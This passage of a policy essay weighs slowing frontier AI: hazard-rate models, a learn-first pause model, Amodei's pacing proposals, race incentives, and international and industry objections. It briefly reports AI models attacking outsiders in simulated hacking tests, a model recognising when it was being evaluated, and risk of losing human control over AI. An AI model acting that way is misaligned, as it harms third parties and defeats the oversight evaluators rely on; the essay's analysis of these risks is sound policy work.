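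Another limit, which may matter more for AI, is that the argument for speed assumes that protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. Aschenbrenner and Trammell give an example in which protection improves at its own pace, dividing the danger by the square of the year number (by 4 in year 2 and by 100 in year 10). Suppose the hazard is 1 percent in the first year. If the underlying danger grows with the square root of the year number, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 3 percent. If people speed up the dangerous technology so that its danger grows with the year number to the power 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that the total grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

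AI could produce this kind of mismatch, because AI agents can speed up AI research within months while legislatures, hospitals and vaccine trials may continue at much the same pace. Differential technological development is meant to prevent this mismatch.

### Who would pay for safety

Carl Shulman made the most serious criticism in the discussion of leopold's draft. He objected that the model treats safety policy as a decision the whole world makes together, weighing consumption against danger, which he said amounts to "assuming away approximately all of the problem".

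Shulman pointed out that a world that decided things this way would have no nuclear arsenals, because nobody would pay to have bombs dropped on them. After the SARS outbreak, it would have invested enough in surveillance and protective equipment to stop COVID-19. Real countries pay the full cost of their precautions but receive only part of the benefit. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so if it counts only American lives, it will value a measure that protects everyone at about 4 percent of its worth. Politicians also care about the next election. Governments build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and getting richer does not remove that fear but does give them more money for weapons.

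Shulman was writing about the early draft, but his objection also applies to the 2024 version, which still assumes the best possible policy. Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge that slowing technology could lower the total risk if policy failed badly enough and for long enough, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that current policy is far from ideal. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can sometimes cooperate, but giving up CFCs did not leave any country weaker than its rivals, whereas companies and governments competing over AI worry that slowing down would weaken them.

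The objection weakens the main reason to expect a safe period after the dangerous one, though it leaves the arithmetic of hazard and time unchanged. If no safe period follows, going faster cannot lower the total risk by reaching safety sooner.

### Learning before advancing

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds what the simple model lacks, a way for people to use a delay to make later technology safer. The model covers the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly all mental work. A laboratory divides its compute among serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. In any month, the hazard is

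(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−*S*),

where *S* is the laboratory's stock of safety knowledge. Because e^(−*S*) multiplies both hazards, safety knowledge protects against old and new models alike. The catastrophe in question is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Good regulation might cut the risk to about 40 percent. If the leaders stopped, a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. The AI Futures Project offered its risk figures only "for the sake of example".

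Gan then asks whether a regulator could guarantee both that the hazard will never exceed 4.9 percent a month and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. If all compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the full reduction would take about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

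Learning first is one policy that can often keep them. The laboratory puts all its compute into safety research for a year and does not advance its capabilities, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so the same capability research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest available for safety research.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research (assumed value = 1) | Risk of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
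|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare compute with customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

Gan's main comparison is between a 75 percent risk at full speed and an 8 percent risk with learning first. The 8 percent figure assumes the weakest safety research for which both of the policy's promises still hold. With research that weak, the risk at full speed would be above 75 percent, so the comparison somewhat understates the benefit of learning first.

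Gan's estimate may also understate the loss. Customers would lose 13 percent of five years' services overall, but they would get nothing at all for the first 30 months. If the period lasted 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the loss would be 43 percent. Gan also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which seems unlikely when companies have stopped serving customers, unless somebody else pays for the chips.

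The cost in services leaves out people who die waiting for better medicine. About 0.8 percent of everyone alive dies each year. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a year's delay spent learning would save more people alive today than it lost if it cut the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points, even if AI would have prevented all those deaths. If the delay removed as large a share of the danger as in Gan's example, it would be worthwhile for almost any full-speed risk above 1 percent. If safety research were unproductive, the delay might save nobody.

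### Early and late pauses

During a pause, a laboratory takes no new step risks but still faces the state risk of the models it already has. In the simplest version of Gan's comparison, the laboratory resumes its old path at its old speed, and a month's pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about

share of later hazard removed × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still.

At the start, pausing for a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8 percent of all later hazard. The cumulative hazard ahead is 1.39, so the pause removes almost 0.12 and adds only about 0.002, because the first models are not very dangerous. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous, and so little development remains, that such a pause adds more hazard than it removes.

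A limit on monthly risk can therefore be a poor policy if the laboratory waits until it reaches the limit before slowing down. In Gan's scenario, such a laboratory uses the same year of delay as one that learns first, but still faces a 65 percent risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, the limit raises the risk to 95 percent. The laboratory then has to move so slowly that it spends years with dangerous models, and the low monthly risk over those years can add up to more than a higher risk over a shorter period.

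The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down is more valuable late in development, because stronger AI systems can help with safety research and going too fast is most dangerous at that stage. Bostrom also prefers a short, late pause. Gan tests this by assuming that the productivity of safety research triples as AI models improve, and finds that an immediate pause is still best. If half of early safety knowledge also becomes useless for the strongest models, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves to the ninth month, but this lowers the risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

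Gan's main scenario also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human experts. If the danger continues after that, what people learn late protects them for longer, which makes a late pause more attractive. Bostrom's preferred pause would probably come in that later period.

### Catching up after a pause

A laboratory that keeps acquiring chips during a pause can resume research at a faster speed. After a year, it will have four times as much compute. In Gan's model this doubles the speed of research, so a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the period by only about five months.

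The catch-up can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything during the pause. Waiting a year with the first, fairly safe model adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, but rushing through the later, more dangerous levels subtracts 0.20. The risk of catastrophe therefore falls from 75 percent to about 70. The same pause in month 15 raises the risk from 75 percent to about 83, because the laboratory spends the year with a much more dangerous model and has fewer levels left to rush through.

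That benefit depends on ζ being 1, so that moving twice as fast only doubles the step hazard per month. If moving faster also makes each step more dangerous, for instance because testers have less time with each model, a rapid catch-up could do more harm than the pause prevented. This is why some people worry about a "compute overhang", a stock of unused chips that allows a sudden leap when a pause ends.

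The learn-first policy avoids the leap by holding capability research to a smaller share of compute after the pause, so someone would have to enforce that limit long after the laboratory had resumed development. Slowing research does not lower the risk by itself. If safety research achieves nothing, a permanent cap that stretches the 18 months to 30 raises the risk by about 5 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at every dangerous level.

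### What would have to be measured

The most important unknown is how much danger a month of safety research removes, and nobody has measured it. Gan derives a rate of 8 percent a month from the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, by treating the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a year's pause at the start with no growth in compute. The other results depend on this rate, so the 8 percent risk under the learn-first policy reflects those judgments and should not be read as a forecast. People who think the full-speed risk is only 5 or 10 percent can still use the model. Gan finds that safety research must be just as productive in that case if the monthly ceiling falls in proportion.

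Developers have some relevant data. In simulated hacking exercises run by Järviniemi and colleagues, the successor to Mythos 5 attacked outsiders about 200 times less often than Mythos 5 did. The rate therefore halved more than seven times within months, while Gan's final model requires about six halvings. But this result covers only one kind of misbehaviour, and the newer model may have recognised the test. Real use, or tests that models cannot recognise, would give a better measurement.

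Researchers would also need to know how well safety methods carry over to stronger models. They could develop a method on one model, apply it unchanged to the next and count how many incidents it still prevents. If most of the benefit disappears with each generation, a long early pause achieves much less.

They would also have to separate state risk from step risk. Incidents clustered in the first weeks of testing a new model would suggest step risk, while a steady rate of incidents over months of use would suggest state risk. The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so it looks more like step risk. Models whose weights anyone can download create state risk that a pause at the leading laboratories would not remove. Comparing hurried and unhurried development projects might show whether haste makes each step more dangerous.

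Slowing down looks best if safety research is productive, its results carry over to stronger models, and most of the danger comes from rushing. Going faster looks better if safety research achieves little and most of the danger comes from existing technology, which later technology will make safe. Any measurement of these conditions would rely on small incidents, however, and a method that prevents 99 percent of those might still fail against a system capable of taking control.

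## Can AI be slowed without slowing everything else?

Slowing frontier AI could lower total risk and still be bad policy if the slowdown also held back useful work or collapsed as soon as one developer ignored it. People have restrained particular technologies before, though usually when much less money was involved.

### Precedents for restraint

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant, or combined, DNA. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have given them genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The moratorium ended in February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed how secure a laboratory had to be for each type of work.

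It helped that few laboratories had the skills and that most of them depended on public grants, which a funder could withdraw. It also helped that almost nobody was losing money. Genentech, the first big company in the field, opened in 1976 and first produced human insulin from bacteria in 1978.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and dozens of countries then outlawed cloning babies. No one is confirmed to have cloned a baby since. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so trying it with people would have been very risky, and infertile couples had other treatments. The restriction also stayed narrow. Biologists went on cloning animals, and in 2013 a team in Oregon used the technique to make human stem cells.

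AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* collects cases like these to rebut the idea that nobody turns down a valuable technology. One example is an American ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Regulators were worried because some vaccinated children in a 1960s trial had developed rheumatic fever, but their rule also blocked later, safer designs, which shows that a narrow restriction can last far too long.

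None of these restrictions threatened a large industry. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Anthropic alone was preparing in September 2026 for a stock market listing that could value it at more than two trillion dollars. The precedents are good evidence that people can keep a restriction narrow, but weak evidence that they will obey one when breaking it would make somebody very rich.

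### From pausing to pacing

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed it the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI.

Dario Amodei thought in 2023 that nobody knew what to do with the extra time a slowdown would provide. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He proposes pacing, which means making frontier AI gain capability more slowly without halting development. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

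His plan has three steps. First, each company admits independent evaluators, who would have desks, badges and company computers and could publish their findings without the company's approval, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The company could remove sensitive information but not embarrassing conclusions. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which would require an exemption from American antitrust law. The third step is to seek agreements with China at four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

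Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI followed. Infobae points out that this lets outsiders check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that neither company has given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

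- Developers must assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and must disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the models, and officials can block dangerous ones.
- Every frontier company must admit independent evaluators.
- Nobody may use a much stronger new model to improve the next generation for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency can extend that period.
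- Officials can stop the training or use of a model whose safety and security do not match its capabilities.

The waiting period, the most original of these, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement by giving human researchers time to study each model before it helps build a successor.

Anthropic has begun to apply a weaker version to itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company is trying a 14-day wait. It has also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January 2027, while smaller research projects continue. It will postpone the run again if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. Dozens of technical staff have moved to that work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

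Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that careful developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that they can.

### How much time pacing would gain

Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's measures would cause only modest delays. Postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the research that improves models would continue in the meantime. If every improved model had to wait 14 days, AI would take over AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later.

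The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first of those milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delay grows because each new generation has to wait again. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they are based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,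 Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Which of them is right depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's policy of learning first needed about a year, assuming a level of productivity that nobody has measured, so five months might be a useful part of the time needed or almost useless. A 60-day rule would at least help settle this, since evaluators could count the problems researchers found and fixed in each waiting period.

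### Why companies seldom stop alone

OpenAI has paused some of its work more than once. It stopped parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a pause from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, so even an eleven-day pause can lead to a lasting improvement.

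Competition limits how much an AI company can slow down on its own. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, recounts that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and told OpenAI they could not judge whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, the company's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones.

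A simple example shows why a company might race to build a powerful model even if it expects a net loss from racing. Suppose two companies can each race or wait. If either builds the model, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which each company loses 100, so each has an expected loss of 20 from disaster, even if it waited. The winner gains 30, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

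| One company's choice | If its rival races | If its rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −5 | 10 |
| Wait | −20 | 0 |

Racing is better for each company whatever its rival does, so both race and both expect to lose 5. If both had waited, neither would have lost anything. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) likewise find that firms may race even when the expected result is negative.

If the prize were 18 instead of 30, racing alone would be worth −2. A company would then wait if it was sure its rival was waiting, but would still race if it was unsure. Independent evaluators could provide that assurance. With a prize of 30, assurance is not enough, because each company would want to race even after confirming that its rival had stopped. A law would have to penalise racing by more than 15 to make waiting the best choice whatever the rival did.

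In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) thinks one company could still usefully pause first. It would stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. The company would fall somewhat behind, but not indefinitely, and its rivals would find it harder to say that stopping is impossible. Anthropic has taken some smaller steps alone, and says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Irving doubts that conditional promises like this are easier to obtain than a unilateral pause, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions.

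### Whether China would slow down too

President Donald Trump rejected the September proposal within a day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation but did not want to give up the American lead over China, because "whoever wins AI wins". He also called the industry's fears a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

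The reaction in China was just as hostile. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times describing the campaign as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and keep China out of global rule-making.

Each objection has some merit. A country that stops while its rival continues will eventually lose its lead, and if the rival builds superintelligence carelessly, the pause will have protected nobody. But that risk depends on how long the pause lasts. If the American lead is about a year, as the AI Futures Project has assumed, a five-month delay would leave more than half of it, while a pause of several years would need China's agreement. The winner might also be unable to control what it had built, contrary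 to the assumption behind Trump's slogan. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, favours a negotiated freeze for that reason, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

Chinese suspicion is understandable because Amodei would keep American controls on chip exports to China. The New Indian Express observes that he is asking the United States to slow down and extend its lead at the same time. It cites a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leading country pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. In that model, the sprint ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut. Sharing evidence about accidents might therefore do more for an agreement than export controls do. In a small step in that direction, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting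 AI incidents.

Verification may be the hardest part of slowing AI. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance. The SALT agreements of the 1970s, which Amodei takes as a model, limited missile launchers that satellites could count. A data centre training a new AI system looks much like one answering users' questions when seen from outside. Amodei accepts that an agreement must be either extremely easy to verify or so limited that cheating would not be a military disaster. That probably rules out a global pause for now, but still allows agreements on bioweapons or accident reporting.

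### Who would gain from a slowdown

The companies calling for a slowdown also lead the field. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that the institute's model is about six months behind the best and that an industry-wide freeze would make the gap permanent. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, warned that smaller firms might have to sell themselves to a leader or close. NPR discloses that it receives financial support from Anthropic, which makes its prominent coverage of these critics more credible.

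Their objection is strong against a freeze that stops everyone where they are. A limit on only the most capable models would at first have the opposite effect, because Bellamy's institute could keep improving until it reached the limit. The cost of complying is a separate problem, because a large company can afford to host evaluators and write risk assessments more easily than a start-up can. The rules should therefore apply only to firms whose models are near the frontier, as Amodei suggests.

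Evaluators' independence also matters. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with a contract that large has a reason to avoid offending its client. A public agency could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on the industry.

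David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would handicap newer rivals. He said that companies frightened by their own models should slow down and stop pretending to need permission. He is right that companies can slow down without permission, as Anthropic did when it postponed a training run. But a company that slows down alone cannot stop a less careful competitor.

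*The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar S, 2026), published in TIME magazine, opposes any coordinated slowdown. Kumar S is the chief executive of Cognizant, which helps businesses install AI, so he has a commercial interest in its rapid spread. Cognizant's *AI Builder Brief* (2026) summarises the article as saying that the future belongs to networks of specialised AI agents with clear roles and limits, and that companies should build in controls before they expand. This is sensible advice for a bank or an insurer, but it does not deal with accidents in the laboratories that develop the models, and most of Cognizant's clients could follow it with the models they already have.

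### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. These harms have roughly five causes.

| Cause | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bad timing | A pause comes too early, seems pointless and makes people unwilling to pause later. Or nobody heeds the warnings, no disaster follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility. |
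| Evasion | Work moves to secret projects, careless developers or armed forces with an exemption. Countries cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. |
| Bad rules | Companies fill in forms instead of reducing risk, or governments acquire powers of control that outlast the danger. |
| The wait itself | People remain exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced, a recession makes them more hostile to one another, or unused chips allow a sudden leap. |
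| Politics | The campaign convinces governments that AI is worth fighting over, or drives some supporters to violence. |

Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these problems is, and some depend heavily on the kind of pause. A 60-day waiting period at half a dozen companies would require no surveillance of the public and would be too short for many chips to accumulate. But it would not cover secret or military projects, and companies could technically comply by calling each new model a minor update.

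Some opponents fear that a temporary pause would become permanent. Investors pay for data centres because they expect stronger models, and if they left, the money and the researchers might not return. Laws can also outlive their purpose, as the strep A rule did. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and the ban stayed in force for more than fifty years. The moratorium on recombinant DNA research, however, lasted only months and had a clear way to end, and the research grew into a large industry. A law that pauses AI should therefore expire unless legislators renew it. Developers would still have customers for their existing models during a pause, which gives investors some reason to stay.

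There is also an accelerationist argument for pacing, which Rao (2026) sums up in the subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Suppose full-speed development carries a 20 percent chance of an accident so bad that governments halt AI for five years. The expected delay is then one year. If pacing takes six months but lowers that chance to 5 percent, the total expected delay is nine months, so the slower policy delivers the benefits sooner. Such a halt is plausible, given that Cruise lost its whole robotaxi business after one badly handled crash.

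Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, signed an open letter in favour of pacing. In a comment reproduced by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he describes pacing as a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

### Keeping the AI that people already have

If developers stopped training stronger models tomorrow, people could keep using the current ones, and companies would still be finding new uses for them years later. India's government already distinguishes training stronger models from other AI work. According to Kumari in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, the government sees no reason to pause its own research, which is mostly about applications and models for Indian languages and public services.

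| What slows down | What arrives later | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training of stronger models | Discoveries that need more capable AI, and growth from automating most work | Use of existing models in hospitals, schools and firms |
| Use of a new model in AI research | The next generation of models | Use of the new model in medicine, business and safety research |
| Adoption of existing AI | Tutoring, translation, help with programming and other present uses | Frontier research, with its risks |

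Slowing the adoption of AI can make sense when the harm comes from its use, as when a hospital tool misses sepsis, but it would not prevent a catastrophe in a laboratory.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers suggested that manufacturers stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of them say they want the arrangement to last about ten years and believe it would not crash the American economy. Inspectors might find it easier to check what a chip can do than to measure how fast a company's AI is improving. But the restriction would also affect work outside frontier AI, since a hospital that wanted to train its own model to read scans would need training chips too.

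How much people would lose from slowing AI depends on what today's AI can eventually do. The website Keep The Future Human argues that AI tools without general intelligence could provide almost everything people want. That may well be true of tutoring or translation, but it is unproven for cures for cancer or ageing, which account for most of the benefit in Bostrom's calculations. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a long pause would put those cures at risk.

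Even a short delay would lead to deaths. About 26 million people die every five months. If new cures could have saved a fifth of them, and pacing delayed those cures by five months, about five million people would die who could have lived. Pacing would then have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points to save more people alive today than it lost.
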